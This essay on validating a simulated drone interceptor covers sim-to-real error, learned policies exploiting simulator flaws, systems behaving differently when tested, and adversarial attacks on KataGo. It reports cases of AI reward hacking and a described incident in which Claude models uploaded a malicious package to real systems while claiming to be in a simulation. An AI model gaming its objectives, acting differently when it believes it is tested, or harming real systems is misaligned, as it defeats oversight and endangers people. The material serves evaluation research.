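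Fifty seconds of flight data was enough largely because the track was known. The drone flew the same 75-metre lap through the same seven gates, so the data covered most of the positions and speeds it would meet in a race. Its software also had a map of the gates and could use them to correct its position estimate. The interceptor has neither advantage because the attacker chooses the route, and 50 seconds of flight would cover only a few of the possible engagements.

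In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) calls this the first such win in an international competition. The organisers allowed no outside tracking, so the drone relied on one camera and its motion sensors. Crashes and repairs could shift the camera slightly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team used the known size and shape of the track's gates to work out the camera's new angle from flight video.

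Researchers simulated each of their drone-control policies 100 times and compared the results with real flights. Real lap times closely matched the simulated averages, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision.

One policy completed 88% of its 43 real flights, close to its simulated rate of around 90%. The rates agreed partly by luck, because the simulated crashes happened under randomly varied physics, while most of the real mishaps came from hardware and development problems. Another policy, which won the time trial, completed five of its seven flights and crashed twice because hard turns overloaded its accelerometer. The team changed the software to ignore the overloaded readings, and the next three flights succeeded.

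Swift also could not detect its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with it. The Delft drone had the same limitation and flew into a rival in a race between four autonomous drones. In January 2026 the human pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final in Abu Dhabi, as Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. According to DroneDJ, Kim and the drone had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate.

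A simulator that predicts a drone's speed well may still predict its crash rate poorly. The interceptor's simulator might predict the time to reach an attacker to within a few per cent but be badly wrong about the win rate.

### Domain randomisation

The Delft team also relied on domain randomisation, as Lockheed Martin did for its missile-evading agents. This means varying the simulator's settings at random during training, so that the policy learns to fly thousands of simulated drones with different drag, motor strength and response times. Bahnam and colleagues varied most settings by 40% or 50%. In their fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed in control.

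Wide variation limits a policy's performance, because one that must cope with a weak motor can't fly as if it always had a strong one. The fastest Delft policy trained with narrower ranges for several settings. In simulated tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, a policy trained with randomisation could not finish a single lap when they made the aerodynamics or the sensor noise more realistic. Their own policy finished, but it had learned from real flight data, and they acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair.

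Randomisation makes a policy more robust, but it doesn't validate the simulator. If the interceptor's 970 wins came from 1,000 runs with randomised settings, it might have won 99% of the time in nine-tenths of the settings and 79% in the rest, for an average of 97%. If the real drone resembles the settings with the 79% win rate, it fails its requirement. Only measurements of the real drone can show which settings it resembles. Engineers also can't randomise a problem they haven't thought of. On the Delft drone, a camera cable picked up electrical interference that corrupted up to 75% of the images in a flight, which varying the simulated drag or motor strength would not have reproduced.

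Li and colleagues also tested policies by averaging each one's scores across many visually different versions of a scene, instead of matching one version to the real scene. This lowered the average *r* from 0.92 to 0.78 and raised the mean maximum rank violation from 0.056 to 0.143. Testers recreating a live trial of the interceptor should therefore set the wind and lighting to match that day's flight, though its engineers still have good reason to randomise both while training the policy.

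## Finding wins that depend on flaws in the simulator

How badly a simulator's errors mislead a buyer depends partly on how engineers developed the policy. The errors tend to raise the policy's score if engineers used the simulator to choose or train it, but may just as easily lower the score if they wrote the policy before simulating it.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose engineers build 1,000 candidate policies for the interceptor, and each would win 80% of real engagements. The simulator's estimate of each policy's win rate is off by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking policy will appear to win about 96% of engagements (80 + 3.2 × 5). The engineers will pick that policy, but it will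 still win only 80% of real engagements.

More runs won't help with a systematic error like this, but testing fewer candidates would, since the best-looking of ten would appear to win only about 88% of the time. When the policies really differ, selection also tends to find one that is better than average. If the true win rates and the simulator's errors each had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-looking policy would appear to win about 94% of the time and really win about 87%, so half of its apparent lead over the average would be real.

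*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect simulation optimisation bias and shows that it is never negative. If engineers optimise a separate policy for each of many slightly wrong simulators, the average of those policies' scores is at least as high as the best average score that any single policy could achieve across all the simulators. This holds even if the simulators' errors average to zero, so a buyer can't dismiss the problem by showing that the simulator is right on average.

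Training is more likely than selection to produce wins that depend on simulator errors. Selection can only pick from the errors that the 1,000 candidates happen to run into, but training keeps producing new candidates that do more of whatever scored well. Suppose some attackers carry a small warning radar and dodge when it detects the interceptor. Because of a coding mistake, the simulated radar detects nothing in a cone beneath it, a gap the real radar doesn't have. Early in training, the interceptor might stray into the cone once in several thousand engagements. It wins because the attacker doesn't dodge, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led there slightly more likely. After millions of engagements, the interceptor may climb through the cone whenever it can.

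In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained neural networks to simulate a four-legged robot, then trained walking policies inside them. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in these networks, but in all 80 episodes in a separate physics model, which stood in for a real robot because Singh didn't have one. The networks had learned from 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which included a fall. The failed policies' simulated movements were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy known to walk.

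Accuracy on recorded data did not prevent this. Singh adjusted a working simulator in 18 ways, and every version predicted recorded walking better than the original over one and eight time steps, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. Forty matched flights of the interceptor have a similar weakness, because they check the simulator only under the conditions those flights covered.

### Documented cases

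The best measurement of how much simulator flaws can distort results comes from indoor robots. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation policies in a real room and in a scanned copy of it, for a total of 810 runs. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, as characters do in many video games, while the real robot stopped. Some policies had learned to take shortcuts by driving into obstacles and sliding around them. Nearly all nine succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

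The researchers investigated that mismatch, and when they turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.84. One policy trained with sliding had scored 0.80 for efficient navigation. Without sliding it scored 0.64, close to its 0.61 on the real robot. Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings that best matched these same runs, so the agreement might be somewhat weaker for new policies, but they also had a physical reason for turning sliding off.

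OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited a movement rule in their simulator. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained hiders and seekers against each other in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it took the box with it.

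The researchers noticed the flaw because they were studying how the agents played. They might have missed it if they had looked only at the numbers, since box movement rose only slightly and a team's reward doesn't always change when it learns a new skill. The hiders responded by learning to lock every box before building, so the flaw had shaped both sides' tactics.

Two collections contain many more cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 accounts from research with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy, alter and select designs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning. The first three cases below come from Lehman and colleagues and the last from Dharna and colleagues.

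| System | What it did | Why it scored well | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for aircraft landing on a carrier | Applied an enormous force | The number grew too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft | Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately |
| Search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Put every atom at the same point | The physics model did not rule this out | Physicists looked at the arrangement |
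| Automatic program repair | Deleted the files that held the correct answers | The scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing | Many perfect scores appeared suddenly, and someone inspected the programs |
| Agents fighting battles in the game StarCraft II | Ran out of the area in which they had control | The game's own competent software took over their units | Researchers looked at the behaviour behind the rising scores |

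A very high score was a warning sign in some of these cases, but in the StarCraft case the scores rose as the researchers had hoped. The interceptor's 97% would not look suspicious either.

Newer AI systems also find wins that depend on simulator flaws. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model write programs that generate solar-panel structures, and scored each structure in a physics simulator. Early winners were about four times as efficient as a flat panel because some of their panels floated in mid-air. The team then penalised any structure with panels that did not connect to the ground. The next winners contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator's light-tracing code missed such small gaps, so panels that should have been in shadow still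 collected light.

The team caught both problems by examining the winning designs, with help from an AI coding agent. After the fixes, the best design beat a human-designed structure with the same panel area by 2.9%, a far smaller improvement than the early scores had suggested.

The oldest famous case comes from a wargame and is harder to judge. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, entered a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat's program EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles to prepare. Most players brought about 20 lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships, while its opponent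 lost 19 of 20.

The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week beforehand, but EURISKO won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if it won a third time, and Lenat withdrew. Lenat, who had encouraged the program's promising ideas and removed its mistakes, gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

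### Flaw, bad criterion or unexpected tactic

Two questions, asked in order, can sort these cases:

1. Would the same actions produce the same result in the real setting?
2. Would the people who wrote the success criterion still call it a success after watching it?

If the actions wouldn't work outside the simulator, the win depends on a flaw in the simulator. If they would work but nobody would call the result a success, the success criterion is badly written. If they would work and people would call the result a success, the system has found a legitimate tactic, however odd it looks.

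EURISKO's fleet was a legitimate tactic in the tournament because it obeyed the rules of the game and only had to win under those rules. The same win could mislead an admiral who used the game to choose real ships. Slow ships might never reach a real battle, and a game that starts with both fleets in place would not show this. The win would then depend on an omission in the simulator, which is another reason to state the intended use first.

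The interceptor's win criterion also has a loophole. The interceptor wins if the attacker never reaches the site, so a policy could learn to knock attackers into the apartment building next door. This tactic would work just as well in reality. The buyer has to rewrite the criterion, because the tactic would still win in a more accurate simulator.

Climbing through the radar's blind cone could be a good tactic or could exploit a flaw in the simulator. If the real radar has the same gap, the interceptor has found a weakness that its designers missed. If it doesn't, the wins are false. The recordings would look identical in both cases, so testers need to check whether the real radar has the gap.

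Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between a flawed reward and a flawed environment "necessarily fuzzy". The StarCraft researchers, for example, changed the simulator so that the game's software could no longer take over, but they could have penalised the agents for leaving the area instead. Wins that depend on either kind of flaw should not count towards the 970, so for a fielding decision the distinction matters mainly because it helps engineers decide what to fix.

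### Five checks, cheapest first

Testers should begin by watching the wins. If 150 of the 970 depend on the same trick, a random sample of 20 has about a 97% chance of including at least one. If only ten do, the chance falls to about 19%, so testers should also pick out the fastest wins, the strangest approach angles and the flights least like anything they have validated. The viewers should include someone who knows the real task. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that found underground rock layouts matching seismic data very well, but an expert who saw them said that nobody with the slightest experience would accept them.

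Watching episodes is useful even when simulated and real success rates are similar. *X2Real* (2026) describes a robot policy that put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but did so differently in simulation than in reality. Testers need good recordings to see such differences, and *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) recommends saving the state at every physics step so that anyone can replay an episode.

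The next check is to remove privileged information, meaning anything the policy receives in simulation that the real system would not have, such as the exact opponent positions in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom and could read the network's internal state. It learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but those movements would not work in the real game.

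The simulator might give the interceptor's policy a signal showing whether the attacker's radar has detected the interceptor. Testers could replace that signal with an estimate based on the interceptor's own sensors. Deleting the signal would be a poor test, because a policy trained with it may fail merely because an input is missing. Even with a realistic estimate, a lower win rate may only mean that the task has become harder. But if the interceptor loses mainly the engagements in which it used to climb through the cone, testers have strong reason to suspect that those wins depended on a flaw in the simulator.

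Testers can then vary the simulator's parameters. The most revealing are often numerical settings with no real-world counterpart, such as the time step, the interval between the simulator's updates. Halving it should barely change the win rate. Lehman and colleagues report that simulated soft robots evolved to have very few cells because the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. Between steps, a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground, and the simulator pushed them out hard enough to propel the robot. A shorter time step would have weakened this effect.

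A win that disappears after a tiny change to the simulation is suspicious, although some genuine tactics also need precision. A win that depends on a flaw can also survive such changes if they don't affect the flaw. For example, changing the wind won't fill a gap in the simulated radar's coverage.

A fourth check is to rerun the policy in a simulator that another team built independently. In the first simulator, errors added about 16 points to the score of the policy chosen from the 1,000 equal candidates. If the second simulator's errors are unrelated to the first's, that policy should score about 80% there. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both teams copied the same radar data, about half of the false advantage will remain and the policy will score about 88%. The second simulator is useful only while engineers keep it out of selection and training. If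 they keep adjusting the policy until it passes in both simulators, they are fitting it to the errors of both.

When two simulators disagree, either could be wrong, so the last check is to try the suspect manoeuvre live. This takes much less flying than measuring a win rate. Testers could hang the real warning radar from a crane and fly the interceptor up through the supposed gap ten times. If the radar detects it every time, the gap almost certainly exists only in the simulator. If they don't have the enemy's radar, they can use a similar one, but they will learn less. Until somebody can settle the question, the cautious course is to count the doubtful wins as losses.

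### Recounting the interceptor's wins

Suppose the checks show that 150 of the 970 wins relied on the false radar gap, and that the interceptor would have lost those engagements without the gap. That leaves 820 genuine wins in 1,000 runs, or 82%, so the interceptor fails its 90% requirement.

Discarding the 150 runs as invalid would be a serious mistake, because the real interceptor would lose those engagements and will still face attackers with warning radars. The remaining 820 wins in 850 runs, or about 96%, would overstate how often it wins.

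The 82% is correct only if the interceptor would have lost all 150 engagements without the gap. It might have won some of them another way. If it had won half, it would have 895 wins, or 89.5%, and would still narrowly fail. Testers can find out how many it would win by correcting the radar model and rerunning the same engagements with the same policy. Engineers may also retrain the policy in the corrected simulator, where it may learn to beat these attackers without relying on a flaw. But the retrained policy is a new policy and needs all five checks again. Brenner and colleagues' search found its second exploit only after they had fixed the first.

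Fixing a simulator's flaws can also raise a score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found that a fixed threshold in a physics engine's collision detection was creating false contacts when robots placed objects in thin-walled containers. With a smaller threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 trials instead of 89. Testers should therefore inspect losses as carefully as wins. If they correct only the errors that helped the drone, they will underestimate its performance, while a developer who corrects only the errors that hurt it will overestimate it.

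### Systems that recognise or assume a simulation

All of these checks rely on the system behaving the same way in the real world as in the simulator when it faces the same situation. It may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

A system doesn't need to be intelligent to behave differently when it is being tested. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria evolved small self-copying programs and tried to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Ofria measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment that always supplied the same inputs. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test missed the fast ones. After Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, some programs began using their speed-increasing abilities only at random, so they sometimes passed the test and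 copied themselves quickly afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself in its normal environment.

An interceptor policy trained only in simulation has had no chance to learn how tests differ from reality. A policy trained in both simulation and the real world could learn to respond to cues that distinguish them, such as unnaturally regular sensor noise. A system built on a language model can also reason explicitly about whether its surroundings are real, and its operators may tell it.

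In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude language models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

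The model had good evidence that it wasn't in a simulation. When researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real. It described the security scanners that installed its package as part of a realistic simulation.

Anthropic's researchers then edited the record of the incident and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for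 a simulated way to upload the package instead.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Testers should likewise avoid relying too heavily on a system's explanations of its own failures.

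The incidents also show a limit of simulated testing. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. On the real internet, they might have refused, or might have called that a simulation too, so Anthropic is cautious about what the replication predicts.

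Suppose the interceptor's manufacturer adds a language model that decides when it is safe to attack. If the model takes more risks when it classifies a scenario as a simulation, where nobody can get hurt, it will win simulated engagements that it would decline over a real town, and the simulated win rate will overstate its performance in the field. If it misclassifies a real town as simulated, the drone may win as often as it did in simulation while endangering the people below.

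Testers can look for both problems by running the same engagement several times, varying whether the cues suggest a simulation or reality, and comparing the model's decisions. Some runs should mix both kinds of cues, because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Testers should also not tell the model that its targets are simulated, and should check what it does on live flights when a person walks into the area.

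## Testing against opponents who adapt

Even if a simulator has no flaws, real attackers may soon stop behaving like the simulated ones. Suppose the interceptor faced two tactics in its 1,000 simulated runs. In 950 runs, the attacker flew straight at the site (tactic A), and the interceptor won every time. In the other 50, the attacker flew low and turned sharply whenever the interceptor came close (tactic B), and the interceptor won only 20. Overall, the interceptor won 970 runs, or 97%.

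A win rate depends on both the system and its opponents. The interceptor's 97% win rate comes from simulations in which one attacker in twenty uses tactic B. The scenario writers chose that proportion, and the enemy can change it. If real attackers all switch to tactic B, the same interceptor will win about 40% of engagements.

The interceptor's win rate drops by 0.6 points for every extra percentage point of attackers who use tactic B, so it falls below 90% once more than a sixth of attackers use B. The simulation included only 50 runs against B. The interceptor won 20 of them, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55% for its win rate against that tactic. Testers should therefore report a separate win rate for each tactic and simulate the rarer tactics more often than they expect attackers to use them.

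### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a fixed policy is the opponent strategy that gives the policy its lowest win rate. If attackers can choose only between A and B, the best response to the interceptor's policy is B, and the interceptor's worst-case win rate is 40%.

A worst-case win rate of 40% could mean that the policy is bad or that the task is hard. Game theorists distinguish these cases by calculating the highest win rate any policy could guarantee, which they call the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst-case win rate falls below that value.

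Suppose the engineers also have a second policy, which wins 70% of engagements against A and 90% against B. An interceptor could choose between the two policies at random before each engagement. If it used the original policy a quarter of the time, it would win 77.5% of engagements against both A (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 70%) and B (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 90%). No other mixture guarantees more, so with these two policies the value of the game is 77.5%, and the original policy's exploitability is 37.5 points. Since no mixture of the two can guarantee the buyer 90%, the engineers need a better policy.

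Real attackers have far more than two options, and nobody can calculate an exact best response in a large game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates one with reinforcement learning. Once testers freeze a policy, it becomes a fixed part of the attacker's environment, so they can train an attacker against it. The damage this attacker does is a lower bound on the damage an ideal attacker could do.

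The bound can be loose. In two games small enough to solve exactly, neural-network attackers inflicted 86% to 97% of the possible damage. In a larger poker game, against a player that always matched its opponent's bet, the trained attacker inflicted only 69%, while an older method with hand-written poker knowledge inflicted 99%. Against a player that acted at random, the trained attacker inflicted 99% and the older method 65%. Testers who use only one kind of attack may therefore badly underestimate how exploitable a system is.

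### Four kinds of test opponent

Scripted opponents follow rules that a programmer wrote. They take few resources to run and are repeatable, so they are good for checking whether a new version of the interceptor has become worse at something the old one could do. But they use only tactics that someone thought to write down. If the programmer had not thought of tactic B, the interceptor would have won all 1,000 runs.

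Self-play produces opponents by training both sides together. The attackers improve as the interceptor does, and they may find tactics that no programmer would have written. But they tend to miss tactics that would beat this interceptor and lose to most other defenders, because training drops a tactic once it starts losing. Leagues of varied agents, such as the one that trained Falco for the AlphaDogfight Trials, reduce this problem but don't remove it.

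Testers can also freeze the interceptor's policy and train an attacker only to beat it. This attacker doesn't have to be good at anything else, so it can find weaknesses peculiar to that policy, but its training may stall before it does. It may also win by exploiting flaws in the simulator, so testers have to check its wins just as they check the interceptor's. And it can use only the actions that the simulator offers, so it can't learn to jam a radio link if the simulator doesn't include one.

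A human red team is a group of people whose job is to defeat the system. They can try tactics the simulator leaves out, such as approaching with the sun behind them or launching a cheap decoy first. But they need time to learn, and Banger's five fights against Falco were probably too few. They also fly far fewer engagements than software does and, as in wargames, may share the developers' assumptions about how an enemy thinks.

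The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing against simulated adversaries, including AI ones, and using red teams after fielding. It acknowledges that assumptions about how adversaries behave may not match real threats. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets binding rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems, requires live-fire testing to include evasion, meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the AI. But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the test procedures are not yet mature, so it does not cover an interceptor whose policy was trained that way.

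### The attacks on KataGo

The most thorough experiments with attackers trained against a frozen system come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a free program, learned Go by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. It searches ahead before each move, and users can set how many positions, called visits, it examines.

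In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. Each attacker started with a random network, which would have lost every game to the full program and learned little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to stronger versions as the attacker improved, and then let KataGo search further ahead.

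The researchers' first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

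Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program and 95.7% against the repaired one. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

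The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, but people can copy its method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

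Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019 without finding either weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Years of ordinary use are therefore poor evidence that a system has no such weakness, at least when users have had little reason to look for one.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, increasing its total training compute by about half, and it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

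Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old design had caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three:

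| Defence | New attack | Visits used by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
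| Vision transformer | A denser version of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack that won two stones was new and needed only 6% as much computing as its victim. The other four attacks used rings of different shapes. A human who understands the ring attack can defend against one shape about as easily as another, but KataGo's training did not carry over smoothly between shapes.

The defences did have some effect. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had already met, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took less computing than finding a new one; in the nine-round experiment, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program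 secure.

KataGo is still very strong in conventional play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost badly to it in the first game of a match in July 2026. In the second, again with a two-stone head start, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and the third, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Three games are too few to prove that the change of plan made the difference, but a one-game test would have missed the change entirely.

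### Why strength did not bring robustness

A program that beats every strong player can still lose to a weak one, because winning is not always transitive. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Some researchers had argued that such loops fade as players get stronger, but KataGo is a counterexample.

The most likely cause is self-play, in which KataGo learned from the positions that arose when it played itself. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a policy that no opponent can exploit, but copies of KataGo presumably seldom tried to build elaborate ring traps, because these are a bad plan against a competent opponent. KataGo therefore had little chance to learn that it misjudged rings. More training of the same kind improved its play in the positions it already met.

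Tseng and colleagues reached a similar view after the vision transformer failed, although they don't rule out that a much deeper network would do better. Wang and colleagues warn that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go has simple rules, no hidden information and few ways to cheat, and KataGo played it far better than any person. An interceptor has to cope with weather, poor images and an enemy who can redesign the attacking drone, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to exploit than KataGo.

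### Drones and air defence in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly real attackers change. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine's overall interception rate fell during 2025, then rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March 2026. A buyer who measured the defences that March might have thought they met a 90% requirement.

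Russia then introduced faster, jet-powered drones. They threaten the cheap defences that make it affordable to stop large raids, as Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. Nearly half of these drones escaped interception at the beginning of the summer, according to Muchitsch (2026) in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*.

Ukraine adapted in turn. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces Ukraine's development of interceptor drones over the year. On 30 September the Ukrainian Air Force reported shooting down or jamming 84% of jet drones, a figure that *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026) links to a single daytime raid. In late October the General Staff gave an interception rate of nearly 60% for one model, the Geran-4, and 80% in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine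 intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones*). Muchitsch writes that by early December the General Staff was reporting 77.4% for jet drones.

These figures come from one side in a war and cover different raids and types of drone, so the differences between them may not mean much. They also measure a whole defence, including F-16s and gun crews as well as interceptor drones. The 84% combines jamming with shooting, so it can't show how much jamming contributed. Both sides were changing at once, so the effect of either side's changes can't be isolated. But the drop from a 90% overall rate to little more than half of the new drones is large, and the recovery took months.

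New defences can bring new weaknesses too. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports that interruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened the improvement in interception rates. A simulator that assumed a perfect data link would not have revealed this weakness.

A faster attacker might be a bigger problem for the hypothetical interceptor than a cleverer one. If the interceptor's top speed is 55 metres per second and the enemy buys drones that fly at 60, the interceptor can never catch one from behind, whatever its policy. Testers would miss this if they let simulated attackers change their tactics but not their equipment.

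### Updates, secrecy and pessimism

Updates clearly help, as Ukraine's recovery suggests. But even if a manufacturer can update the interceptor as fast as the enemy adapts, the interceptor will win fewer engagements until each update arrives. Suppose the enemy finds a new tactic every 26 weeks, and the interceptor wins 40% of engagements until engineers fix the problem and 95% afterwards. If each fix takes six weeks, the interceptor wins only about 82% on average. To average 90%, engineers would have to diagnose the problem, retrain the policy, test it and install it within about 16 days. These figures assume the enemy attacks at a steady rate. It would probably attack more while its new tactic was working, which would lower the average.

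A fix may also stop only the attack that prompted it, as happened with KataGo. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in the security of machine-learning models. Developers trained models to resist simple attacks, attackers switched to multi-step ones, developers found a defence against those, and attackers broke that too. The manufacturer's promise of updates is therefore worth more if the manufacturer can show how long its previous fixes took and how well they worked against new attacks.

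Keeping the interceptor's policy secret also slows opponents. The original KataGo attacker, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An enemy without a copy of the policy would face a similar handicap. But Pelrine needed only game records, and the enemy will have records of its own attacks.

The enemy may not need a computer to find the better tactic. Suppose it sends 20 drones a week and, as in the simulation, one in twenty uses tactic B. After five weeks, none of the 95 drones that used tactic A has got through, but there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one of the five that used B has. Anyone who compared the flights would know which tactic to try next. Secrecy might delay this by a few weeks, or longer if the enemy can't see what happened to its drones.

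The reply that worst-case scores are too pessimistic is stronger. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since both lose every game to a best response, even though the first is obviously the better player. They suggest also measuring how hard it is to learn to beat a system, for example by how much training an attacker needs.

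Real enemies also have limited money, skill and time. If tactic B required a drone that cost fifty times as much, few attackers might use it, and the 40% would matter little in practice. If it required only a different flight plan, the buyer should expect it within weeks. A useful test therefore measures how badly the interceptor does against the best attack that a particular enemy has the means to find.

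### A stopping rule for adversarial testing

Testers can never try every attack, so they need a reason to stop that doesn't depend on their being tired or out of money. They can base one on the opponent's budget, which the buyer should state before testing begins. For the interceptor, it might consist of a copy of the policy taken from a crashed drone, ten million simulated engagements, five skilled pilots for four weeks, and any attacking drone that costs less than $5,000. The rule could then work as follows:

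1. Freeze the interceptor's policy and hardware.
2. Give the whole budget to each of several independent teams, which start from different ideas and use different methods.
3. Check each team's best attack for simulator exploitation, with live flights if necessary.
4. Run every attack that survives this check in 500 new engagements. The interceptor passes only if it wins at least 475 against each attack.
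5. Stop when a confirmed attack makes the interceptor fail, or when every team has spent its budget.
6. If engineers change the policy, start again with a full budget.

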